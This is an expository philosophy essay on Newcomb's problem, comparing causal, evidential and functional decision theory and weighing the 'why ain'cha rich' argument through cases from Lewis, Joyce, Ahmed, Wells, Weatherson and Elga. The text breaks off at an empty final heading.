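# Can a decision theory be judged by how it performs when the agent's mind is read?

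## What is the dispute about, and what do the rival theories advise?

Decision theorists study rational choice. They take an agent's beliefs and wants as given and work out which available act would serve those wants best. The leading theories agree in most everyday situations, but they disagree when somebody has forecast what the agent will do and set the payoffs accordingly. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published nine years later.

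An agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can change what it contains. She knows all of this, and that his forecasts are very reliable.

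| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asked readers to imagine a being, possibly from another planet, that had never, as far as they knew, wrongly predicted their choices. Later writers tend to specify the predictor's accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give theirs a record of 99% correct predictions. The method of prediction hardly matters for the puzzle. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, pointed out that the prediction need not come before the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. He also noted that the predictor could be a computer, or a copy of the agent in a copy of her situation.

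Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the right answer perfectly clear, but people divide almost evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the same article, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one.

### The argument for taking both boxes

The argument for two-boxing uses no probabilities. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. The agent does not know which situation she is in, but she cannot change it, and in either one she gets $1,000 more by taking both. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, which in decision theory means that it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some.

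The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this by giving the agent a friend who helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in the opaque one, and has promised to signal which choice would leave the agent richer. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows the advice before she gets it, and could follow it even if there were no friend. We normally rely on probabilities because we do not know which act is best in light of all the facts, but here the agent seems to know which act that is.

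*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes James Joyce's retelling of Newcomb's problem, which has no boxes. A rich psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He explains that last Friday he deposited a million dollars in your account if he thought you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he thought you would accept it. It is hard to see how refusing the bill on Monday could put anything into the account.

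But dominance arguments can fail. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in either case she would have more fun if she didn't study, and that she should therefore not study. She has overlooked that studying changes her chance of passing. A dominance argument works only if the states of the world are independent of the acts, but this independence can be either causal or evidential. The contents of the opaque box are *causally* independent of what the agent does but not *evidentially* independent of it, because her taking one box is excellent evidence that the box is full. As Greene notes, causal decision theorists require only causal independence and so accept the dominance argument, whereas evidential decision theorists require evidential independence and reject it. A one-boxer can say that the two-boxer repeats the student's mistake. The two-boxer can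 answer that the student overlooked an effect of studying, whereas taking one box has no effect on what the opaque box contains.

### Three readings of "if"

All the theories in the dispute give the student the same advice, and they give it by way of expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, take each outcome the act might have, multiply its value to the agent (its utility) by its probability if she performs the act, and add up the products:

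EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

where a is the act and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works this through for the student. Say that she values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2, and that she gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study.

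Everything now turns on the little word "if" in the formula. The rival theories share the rest.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that an agent should choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value. It reads "if" as ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given that she performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Put roughly, she should do whatever she would be happiest to learn that she had done. Take a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and let utility be proportional to money. Given that she takes one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full; given that she takes both, it is 1% likely to be full. So:

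One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT takes one box, and by a wide margin.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, a letter he wrote in May 1972, set out an early version. An act can be evidence of something good without doing anything to bring it about, and in that case, he wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for acting. He proposed replacing the conditional probability with the probability that the outcome *would* come about if the agent *were* to act. A common modern notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, writes this with a "do" operator:

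EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

To evaluate do(a), reach into the model of the situation, set the act to a by hand, let the change run forward to whatever the act causes, and leave everything else where it was. The prediction is not among the effects of the act, so it stays put. Write p for the probability that the opaque box is full. Then:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

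Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever p is. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison, so Lewis could recommend two-boxing however good the forecasts are.

An agent who knows that she follows CDT, and knows how good the predictor is, should think the box almost certainly empty, with p at about 0.01. She then expects $10,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. A follower of EDT agrees about the value of two-boxing but values one-boxing $980,000 more highly, because nearly everyone who one-boxes finds a million. The follower of CDT instead asks what would happen if she left the $1,000 behind, given what is already in this box, and concludes that she would most likely get nothing.

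There are several formulations of CDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they give equivalent recommendations whenever a case meets their background assumptions, and Newcomb's problem is such a case. Lewis's own version is helpful for seeing the structure. He has the agent list hypotheses K about how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does now, and then compute

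EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a)

Only two hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. Either the agent gets the million whatever she does, or she cannot get it at all. Under both, she gets the thousand if she takes it. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis complained that the noncausal theory recommends "managing the news", that is, acting to get good news about matters one cannot control.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later arrival. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in a predictor's forecast. The idea is easiest to see with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, yet it makes no sense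 to imagine one of them correctly showing a different sum while the other stays the same, because both depend on a single fact of arithmetic. Likewise, a good predictor has in effect run the agent's reasoning in advance, perhaps in his head or on a machine. Her act and his forecast are two outputs of one procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and they build it into the formula by moving the intervention from the act to the procedure:

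EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(the procedure outputs a)) × U(o)

Whichever choice the procedure outputs, the agent makes that choice and the predictor has foreseen it 99% of the time. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so an agent who follows FDT takes one box. EDT uses the same figures, but the FDT agent counts the link between her act and the prediction because the predictor was modelling her procedure. She would ignore a merely statistical link.

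This gives Yudkowsky and Soares a reply to the dominance argument. They say that holding the prediction fixed while switching the act is like asking what would follow if the calculator showed 3159 while the sum remained 7336. They also point out that every method of imagining alternative acts has its own notion of dominance. If the agent instead holds fixed the fact that the prediction nearly always matches the act, then switching from one box to two makes her worse off. On this view, the dominance argument restates CDT and cannot independently support it. That seems right, but the alternative notion of dominance has a similar limitation, since a causal decision theorist who thinks that causal dependence is the kind that matters will see no reason to adopt it.

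FDT also has a foundational gap, which its inventors acknowledge. It requires an agent to consider what would happen if a fixed procedure gave a different output on a given input. Logic determines that output, so a different one is impossible, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason about such impossibilities. The formula works once someone supplies a correct map of what depends on the procedure's output, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe deriving such a map from observation as perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

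### How good must the predictor be?

Ninety-nine per cent is far more than the puzzle requires. Let the predictor be right with probability q, whichever way the agent chooses. One-boxing then pays q × $1,000,000 on average. Two-boxing pays $1,000 for certain, plus a million whenever the predictor has got it wrong, which comes to (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing pays more on average when

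q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

and so when 2q > 1.001, or q > 0.5005. A predictor who is right 50.05% of the time, barely better than a coin, brings the two averages level. At 60% the one-boxer already averages $600,000 against the two-boxer's $401,000.

Lewis gives the result in a more general form. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. One-boxing has the higher average exactly when the predictor's reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2. Reliability here is the average of his chance of being right if the agent takes the thousand and his chance of being right if she declines it. For example, a predictor who put the million in the box for everyone would be right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so his reliability would be 50%, and anybody dealing with him should take both boxes. If money brings diminishing returns, r rises above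 0.001, but the threshold stays close to 50%. It is 50.5% if the million is worth only a hundred times the thousand.

So the theories conflict whether or not the mind reading is perfect. Some philosophers think that two-boxing becomes absurd once the prediction is certain to be correct, since the only possible payoffs are then a million for one-boxing and a thousand for two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the causal theorist's reply that an agent who one-boxes in that case gets her million but would still have done better by taking both boxes.

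### A box she can see into, and a lesion

Newcomb's problem by itself leaves EDT and FDT on the same side. Two further cases pull them apart.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes are see-through. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if he expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw both boxes full. Greene traces the case to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper; Yudkowsky and Soares credit their version to Gary Drescher. Suppose the agent sees a million dollars in the second box. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, as in the original problem. A follower of EDT now takes both as well, because her choice can no longer be evidence about something she already knows, so she simply compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. A competent predictor foresees these choices, so both agents will almost always find the second box empty.

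The follower of FDT leaves the thousand. She evaluates what her procedure should output when she sees a full box, and she counts how that output affects whether she sees one at all. If the output is "one box", she sees the million 99% of the time and takes it; in the remaining 1% she faces an empty box and takes the thousand, for an average of $990,010. If the output is "both", the average is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Many people who are happy to one-box in the original problem balk at this, because she can see all the money and it will not vanish, yet she leaves a thousand dollars behind.

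The smoking lesion is a case in which EDT seems to give bad advice. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and everyone without it abstains, the expected values under EDT are $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking, the same as in Newcomb's problem, so an agent who follows EDT abstains. This looks foolish, because she gives up a pleasure to avoid bad news without lowering her chance of cancer. An agent who follows CDT smokes, because her choice has no effect on the lesion. An agent who follows FDT also smokes, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains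 no model of anyone's reasoning.

Defenders of EDT have an answer, which philosophers call the tickle defence. The lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, and the agent can presumably feel whether she has that desire. Once she has taken the desire into account, lighting the cigarette tells her nothing more about the lesion, and EDT permits her to smoke. Ellery Eells extended this line of thought to Newcomb's problem: an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has the evidence that her choice would have provided, so she should take both boxes even by evidential standards. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves consider the lesion story badly confused and keep it for its historical importance. The standard version of EDT, without Eells's refinement, compares with its rivals like this:

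| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |

The dispute is about whether CDT's results in Newcomb's problem are evidence against it. Agents who follow CDT end up poor in both versions of the problem because a predictor foresaw that they would follow it. One-boxers count this against the theory, while its defenders reply that the predictor rewards irrational choices or that nobody ever meets such a predictor.

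## Do the one-boxers' riches show that two-boxing is a mistake?

One-boxers have a taunt for two-boxers: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call the challenge behind it the best-known argument for EDT. As Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reports their version, it has four steps:

1. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem get more, on average, than people who take both.
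2. Anybody can see this in advance.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

So far the argument has not involved rationality. Ahmed and Price then add that if everyone knows the strategy CDT calls irrational will do better on average, that strategy is the rational one.

Both sides accept the first two steps, which follow from the description of the predictor. A causal decision theorist can also accept the third and fourth steps if "does better" only means "wins more on average". If it means that an agent would get more by taking one box than by taking both, she rejects step 3, because she thinks an agent always gets $1,000 less by taking one box. Either way, she denies that the averages show which choice is rational.

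### Riches reserved for the irrational

Gibbard and Harper gave the classic reply in 1978. They granted that one-boxers get rich, but concluded that if someone predicts behaviour well and "rewards predicted irrationality richly", then irrational people will do well. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) quotes this conclusion and argues that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because when they chose "there were no millions to be had". In his view, they are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Lewis preferred to say that the predictor *pre-rewards* irrationality, since the money is in place before anyone acts and the act does not cause it to be there.

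Lewis did not expect this to persuade a one-boxer. He asked whether the two sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be, and he concluded that they could not. Suppose the predictor announces that he will now fill the opaque box only when he expects the agent to make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational.

- If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million, and EDT recommends it.
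- If it is two-boxing, then two-boxing is excellent evidence of a million, and EDT recommends that.
- If EDT ranks the choices equally, the predictor never leaves a million, and EDT recommends taking both boxes for the sake of the thousand.

Each case contradicts itself, so nobody could carry out the new policy on an agent who knows about it and trusts the forecasts. A predictor can enrich people whom EDT counts as irrational only if it takes them by surprise, and Lewis admitted that two-boxers in Newcomb's problem know what to expect. An evidentialist can therefore consistently reject Gibbard and Harper's moral, and a causalist can consistently keep it, a situation Lewis called a "standoff".

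As Greene points out, the predictor fills the box when he predicts one-boxing, and a problem in which he filled it when he predicted irrationality would be very different. So the charge that he rewards irrationality is also flawed. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where he imagines a superbeing who rewards only people who describe their options in English and then choose the last one in alphabetical order. That being rewards a way of thinking, and would give nothing to someone who made the same choice for another reason. Newcomb's predictor pays every predicted one-boxer, whether she follows EDT, follows FDT, or just likes the look of the opaque box.

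In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Ahmed's defence of the argument, Schwarz gives an example of real favouritism. The host of a dinner for decision theorists offers a five-star menu to guests who have endorsed CDT, and a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread to guests who have endorsed EDT. The CDT group eats better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT. Newcomb's problem does not favour one school in that way, although this doesn't settle exactly when a problem is fair.

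Two-boxers can still give the classic reply that the predictor enriches people who go on to choose irrationally, but only if they have shown independently that one-boxing is irrational. The reply then defends CDT against the taunt without giving anyone a reason to believe CDT. Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis in this modest way. He thinks that anyone who judges choices by the effects of acts should accept that rational agents end up worse off here, and should stop blaming the predictor. This criticism does not affect Lewis's remark that there were no millions to be had, since that remark does not blame the predictor.

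### Irene's options

James Joyce built a stronger reply on that remark in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes at length. Two people meet Joyce's psychologist and are offered his thousand-dollar bill. Irene refuses it and is rich, while Rachel, a causal decision theorist, takes it and is not. When Irene asks why she isn't rich, Rachel says that she and the psychologist both knew she was the type who takes the money, so the thousand dollars she got was the most she could have got, whatever she did.

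When Irene presses her, Rachel admits that she wishes she were the refusing type. But Joyce writes that Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

When the predictor is right, a one-boxer has chosen between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and taken the smaller sum, while a two-boxer has chosen between $0 and $1,000 and taken the larger. Schwarz remarks that leaving with a million is no great achievement for the one-boxer. The difference in their winnings mostly reflects the difference in what they were offered. This reply doesn't depend on first showing that one-boxers are irrational, but it does assume that the contents of the opaque box are part of an agent's opportunities, not something her choice should get credit for.

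Wells supports Joyce's reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the usual ones, but the opaque box contains $1 million only if a highly reliable observer judged yesterday that the agent has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and gets $1 million, while green-eyed Green takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is far richer even though he forgoes $1,000 each time, and Green could not have done better.

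Wells treats the taunt as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, supposedly because their choice is rational. In Bluecomb, the obvious explanation for Blue's wealth is eye colour. Suppose Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. That property then explains the one-boxers' wealth in the same way.

Wells allows that wealth can sometimes indicate rationality. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and people may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Both groups are equally likely to get the cheque, so the difference in their average outcomes reflects their choices.

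Bluecomb shows that a higher average is not enough to establish rationality, but it is less clear that it settles Newcomb's problem. In Bluecomb, the million goes to people with blue eyes whatever they choose, so a blue-eyed two-boxer would collect $1,001,000 every month and a green-eyed one-boxer would collect nothing. Newcomb's problem has no group of two-boxers who regularly get rich. Wells himself notes that EDT recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb, because an agent who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the opaque box from her choice. An evidentialist can therefore agree with him about Blue and Green and still think that Irene chose well.

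Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, has a one-boxer called Erica and a two-boxer called Chloe argue about which averages to compare. Their predictor is right 90% of the time. If Erica played over and over, she would find the opaque box full in 90% of her games, whereas Chloe would find it full in 10% of hers. We can ask how each strategy would do, on average, against each of these runs of boxes:

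| | Boxes that a one-boxer meets (90% full) | Boxes that a two-boxer meets (10% full) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box every time | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes every time | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares her $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe thinks this comparison is unfair because it credits Erica for being offered better boxes. She compares the figures within a column, where two-boxing is always $1,000 ahead. She thinks rationality is shown by the wealth people create from the opportunities they get, not the wealth they end up with.

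A one-boxer can object that two of these four figures describe runs nobody should expect. Someone who took both boxes every time would not keep finding nine in ten of them full. Chloe can agree, because she uses the figure to ask what Erica could have added to the money already in front of her. It doesn't matter for that question that two-boxers rarely see so much.

### Should Rachel envy Irene?

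Yudkowsky thinks that Joyce's Rachel reveals her mistake when she admits that she would like to be Irene's type. He holds that a rational agent never envies another person's mere choice, and his advice is "Just do the act you envy." Envying someone's genes would make sense if the predictor rewarded genes. But this predictor rewards a predicted choice, however the agent arrives at it, and Rachel can choose whatever she likes, so she envies only Irene's choice.

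He also distrusts correcting for advantages. By the same method, someone could argue that people who don't jump off a cliff have an unfair head start over those who do. Discounting their survival for that reason would mean redefining winning as following one's favourite procedure.

The causalist replies that the cliff case is different, because staying on top would have kept the jumper alive, whereas nothing Rachel could have done would have got her the million. Her account was empty, so if she had done what Irene did, she would have gone home with nothing. Rachel envies Irene for having been expected to act that way, not for the act itself.

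Whether this answer works depends on what counts as a choice. If Irene's choice is something she does on Monday, Rachel has no reason to envy it, since it would have cost her $1,000. If it is the output of a procedure that the psychologist had already worked through on Friday, as defenders of FDT hold, then the full bank account comes with the choice and Rachel does envy it. Both sides can accept Yudkowsky's principle and apply it differently.

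Yudkowsky has another test. Suppose you were confident that an extra hour of thought would convince you that one-boxing was rational. He suggests that you would want to spend that hour, since you would then take one box and find it full. This would be odd, because we normally think to find out which choice is best, not to justify one we have already picked. A causalist would happily spend the hour *before* the predictor examined her. Schwarz notes that everyone agrees an agent who could decide at that stage how she was going to choose should make herself a one-boxer. Once the boxes are in place, the causalist thinks the hour would only cost her $1,000. The test makes her position uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that it is inconsistent.

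### What counts as an opportunity?

Ahmed grants Joyce's premise that we should compare only people with equal opportunities, but he tries to rebut Joyce's reply by distinguishing two kinds of opportunity. Jack Spencer explains the argument in his review of *Newcomb's Problem*, a collection of essays that Ahmed edited in 2018.

An agent has a *C-opportunity* to get a prize if her act gets it for her, or if another act would have got it or given her a non-negligible chance of it. Two-boxers with an empty box have no C-opportunity to get a million. An agent has an *E-opportunity* when her confidence that something is true varies with what she currently intends to do. Everyone deliberating about Newcomb's problem is more confident of getting a million when she leans towards taking one box, so they all have the same E-opportunities, and the one-boxers among them end up richer.

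Spencer objects that we could give people E-opportunities by deluding them. Poor Americans with no way of becoming rich would have an E-opportunity to do so if we convinced them that hard work would make them rich. That is a good reason to doubt that having an E-opportunity is enough to have an opportunity. Ahmed could answer that nobody has deluded the one-boxer, who expects $1,000,000 and nearly always gets it. But accurate expectations are not obviously the same as opportunities, and it is still natural to say that someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 has the better opportunities.

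Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, gives a different argument, starting with an example from the philosophy of free will. A neurosurgeon called Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If the chip detects the first sign that Jones is about to vote for the wrong candidate, Black will make him vote for the right one. Jones votes for the right one on his own, so Black does nothing. Harry Frankfurt, who invented cases like this, held that Jones is responsible for his vote even though he could not have done otherwise.

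Ahmed turns Black into a predictor. Jones can now press button O, which pays him $1,000, or button M, which pays him nothing. A certain brain pattern always appears a few seconds before anyone decides to press M. If the chip detects it, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. Jones knows all this. He presses O without ever having shown the pattern, collects $1,000, and explains, as Rachel did, that he never had an opportunity to get more.

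But nobody was stopping Jones from pressing M. Black had arranged things so that Jones could not press M without getting a million, just as he had earlier arranged things so that Jones could not vote for the wrong candidate. If Jones could press M, then he could have got a million.

As Ahmed says, the conclusion applies only to people who agree that Black deprives Jones of opportunities just by standing ready to intervene. A causalist can deny this, or can argue that Jones, lacking the brain pattern, was unable to press M in the next few seconds, an objection Ahmed discusses. The argument also requires a perfect connection between pressing M and getting the million. If the chip missed the pattern one time in a hundred, Jones could press M and get nothing, and the last step would fail. So the argument challenges causalists who share Frankfurt's view of such cases, but it does not show that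 two-boxers in the ordinary problem could have gotten a million.

### From "foreseeably richer" to "more rational"

People who fly First Class are, on average, foreseeably richer than people who fly Economy, but that is no reason to buy a First Class ticket. Schwarz uses this example to show that the last step of the argument does not hold as it stands, and no decision theory in the dispute implies that it should. The step needs the extra premise that the people whose winnings we are comparing faced the same choice. The dispute is then about what makes two choices the same.

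According to Schwarz, Ahmed answers in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that two people face the same choice only if they have the same relevant information. The air travellers know how much money they have, so the richer and poorer ones face different choices. The same reasoning applies to the transparent Newcomb problem, where followers of FDT end up richer than followers of EDT. Someone who sees an empty box cannot foresee getting a million from it, whatever he does, so Ahmed denies that EDT recommends a foreseeably worse option.

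Frank Arntzenius proposed a bet that tests this answer. The Yankees beat the Red Sox nine times out of ten. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If he says it will, she would win $2 by betting on the Red Sox and only $1 by betting on the Yankees. If he says it won't, she would lose $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. An agent who follows EDT therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while an agent who follows CDT always bets on the Yankees and wins an average of 70 cents.

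Ahmed replies that an agent who has just heard that she will win can foresee a better return from betting on the Red Sox. He and Price had already objected that Arntzenius averaged over the wrong population of acts, and that the example was subtly incoherent. Schwarz accepts that EDT does not "foreseeably" do worse in Ahmed's sense, but asks why we should judge decision theories by what is foreseeable in that sense. Calculating an act's expected payoff from the agent's evidence, using ordinary conditional probabilities, is simply applying EDT. Wells makes the same complaint about versions of the argument that assume rational agents maximise expected return.

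Schwarz thinks that two people face the same choice only if all the relevant facts outside their control are the same, including what is in the opaque box. If we group people this way, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers in every group. Ahmed objects that nobody has justified this grouping without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but says the same is true of Ahmed's grouping.

Plain averages favour the one-boxer but prove too much, since they would also recommend buying First Class tickets, whose buyers are richer on average. Averages among people with the same information support one-boxing only if evidence is what matters. Weatherson develops the objection to plain averages with a game in which they count against EDT.

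A fair coin lands, and only the agent sees the result. She then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon hears her and guesses how the coin landed. He has already predicted her plan, meaning what she would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails. If her announcement reveals the coin, he guesses right. If he expected the same announcement either way, or if she surprises him, he guesses at random. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are:

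| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads she should say "Up". After tails, EDT recommends "Down". Saying "Down" is evidence that the demon foresaw it, in which case he will guess tails and she will get 44. Saying "Up" is evidence that he expected her to say "Up" however the coin landed, in which case he will guess at random and she will get 34 on average. Her announcement therefore always reveals how the coin landed, and she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

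Gallow has defended a causal theory that recommends "Up" after tails as well. If an agent follows it, her choice doesn't reveal how the coin landed, so the demon always guesses at random. Her four possible payoffs are then equally likely and average 127. If the taunt works against CDT in Newcomb's problem, followers of Gallow's theory can use it against EDT here. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot coherently rely on the argument. He does not conclude that Gallow's theory is right, since its followers still end up poorer in Newcomb's problem.

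This is especially awkward because the two theories differ only in what they recommend after tails, yet the 400 is a payoff after heads. If we reduced that payoff to anything below 60, EDT would have the higher average again, although neither theory's recommendations would have changed.

An evidentialist can answer that we should start counting only once she has seen tails. After that, she gets 44, and the follower of Gallow's theory averages 34. But she has then gone back from plain averages to averages among people with the same information, which Schwarz says presuppose EDT. Weatherson leaves open whether the argument can help theories that assess whole plans, such as FDT, because for them it may matter which theory an agent would have done best to adopt at the start.

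The argument seems to end in deadlock. Both sides could accept that a fair comparison holds everything equal except people's choices and whatever those choices make a difference to, but they disagree about what counts as making a difference. A causalist says that taking one box makes no difference to what is in it, so the comparison between Irene and Rachel is unfair. An evidentialist says that a choice makes the relevant difference by changing what the agent should expect, so the comparison is fair. The one-boxers' riches are therefore evidence against CDT only for someone who has already rejected the causal answer. Chloe's comparison within the columns is no more neutral, because it assumes the causal answer.

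Asking which behaviour looks absurd doesn't easily break the deadlock either. In the short play *Newcomb University* (Elga 2019), Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into special electrical outlets. Each outlet has a brain scanner that predicts whether a passer-by will touch it. If the scanner predicts a touch, the outlet shocks the passer-by whether or not they touch it, but the shock is slightly worse if they don't. If the scanner predicts no touch, the outlet gives no shock, and it plays a pleasant melody if touched. Touching is better in either case, so Causey touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time, while students and cats walk by unharmed.

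A visitor who has watched this with dismay then meets Professor Evidentia, who points a stun gun at her, believing it is for the visitor's own good. Last week a device predicted whether Evidentia would shock the visitor today, and it gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that Evidentia would not. Shocking the visitor now is therefore evidence that she escaped the twenty. The visitor remembers whether she received them and offers to tell Evidentia, who puts her fingers in her ears. If Evidentia found out, she would see no point in firing, and the device would probably have predicted that and given the visitor the twenty shocks.

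Elga points out that the two professors' situations have the same structure, and that almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both choose wrongly, even though it is tempting to call both irrational. He suspects that our intuitions are swayed by superficial details, for instance because we can't quite stop thinking of Causey's outlets as ordinary ones. He concludes that a full defence of either theory has to explain why the opposite answer is so tempting.

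## Does any theory still lose when everyone has the same opportunities?

If Newcomb's problem is a bad test because it offers two-boxers less money, a better test would give everyone the same opportunities in a case where the theories still recommend different choices. Wells claims to have found such a case, and evidentialists end up poorer than causalists in it. Other philosophers have built cases in which causalists give away money that anyone could have kept.

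### A coin, a light and a fee

Wells starts from his fair-coin game, in which a box contains either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pointlessly pay $3,000 for it.

He then adds a reliable predictor, who arrives after the coin toss, forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box, and sets a light as follows:

| | Box contains the cheque | Box contains the invoice |
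|---|---|---|
| He expects her to take it for free | Light on | On or off at random |
| He expects her to pay for it | On or off at random | Light off |

At stage one, the agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. At stage two, she can pay $3,000 for the box or take it for free.

We begin with stage two and assume that the predictor never makes a mistake. Suppose Eva, who follows EDT, looks and finds the light on. If she pays for the box, the predictor foresaw that, and in that case the light would be on only if the box contained the cheque. So paying guarantees her $3,000 after the price. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-third chance that it contains the invoice. Her expected gain is then 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667, which is less than $3,000, so she pays.

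If the light is off, taking the box for free guarantees that it contains the invoice, so she loses $4,000. Paying leaves a one-third chance of the cheque, for an expected value of 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667. She pays again because this is a slightly smaller loss.

Eva can work all this out at stage one. Before she sees the light, the cheque is 50% likely whatever she is going to do, so the averages are the same as in the original game. She loses $2,000 on average if she pays for the box and gains $1,000 if she takes it for free. She would prefer to take it for free, but she knows she will pay for it if she looks at the light. So she pays the $2,000 fee and then takes the box without paying for it, which leaves her with an average loss of $1,000 after the fee.

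Casey, who follows CDT, knows that paying $3,000 cannot change what is in the box. She looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that the theories give the same advice if the predictor is right only 99% of the time.

Eva and Casey find the cheque equally often, because the coin settled the contents before the predictor did anything, and his forecast affects only the light. Wells therefore turns the taunt on the evidentialists: "when it's fair, why ya poor?" Eva envies Casey's decisions in this case, whereas in Newcomb's problem Casey envies the money the predictor left Eva.

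An evidentialist might answer that Eva loses only because she can't commit in advance. If she could commit at stage one to looking and then taking the box for free, EDT would tell her to do so, and she would do as well as Casey. Wells replies that Casey can't commit in advance either, so this inability can't explain why Eva does worse.

### Ahmed's defence of Eva

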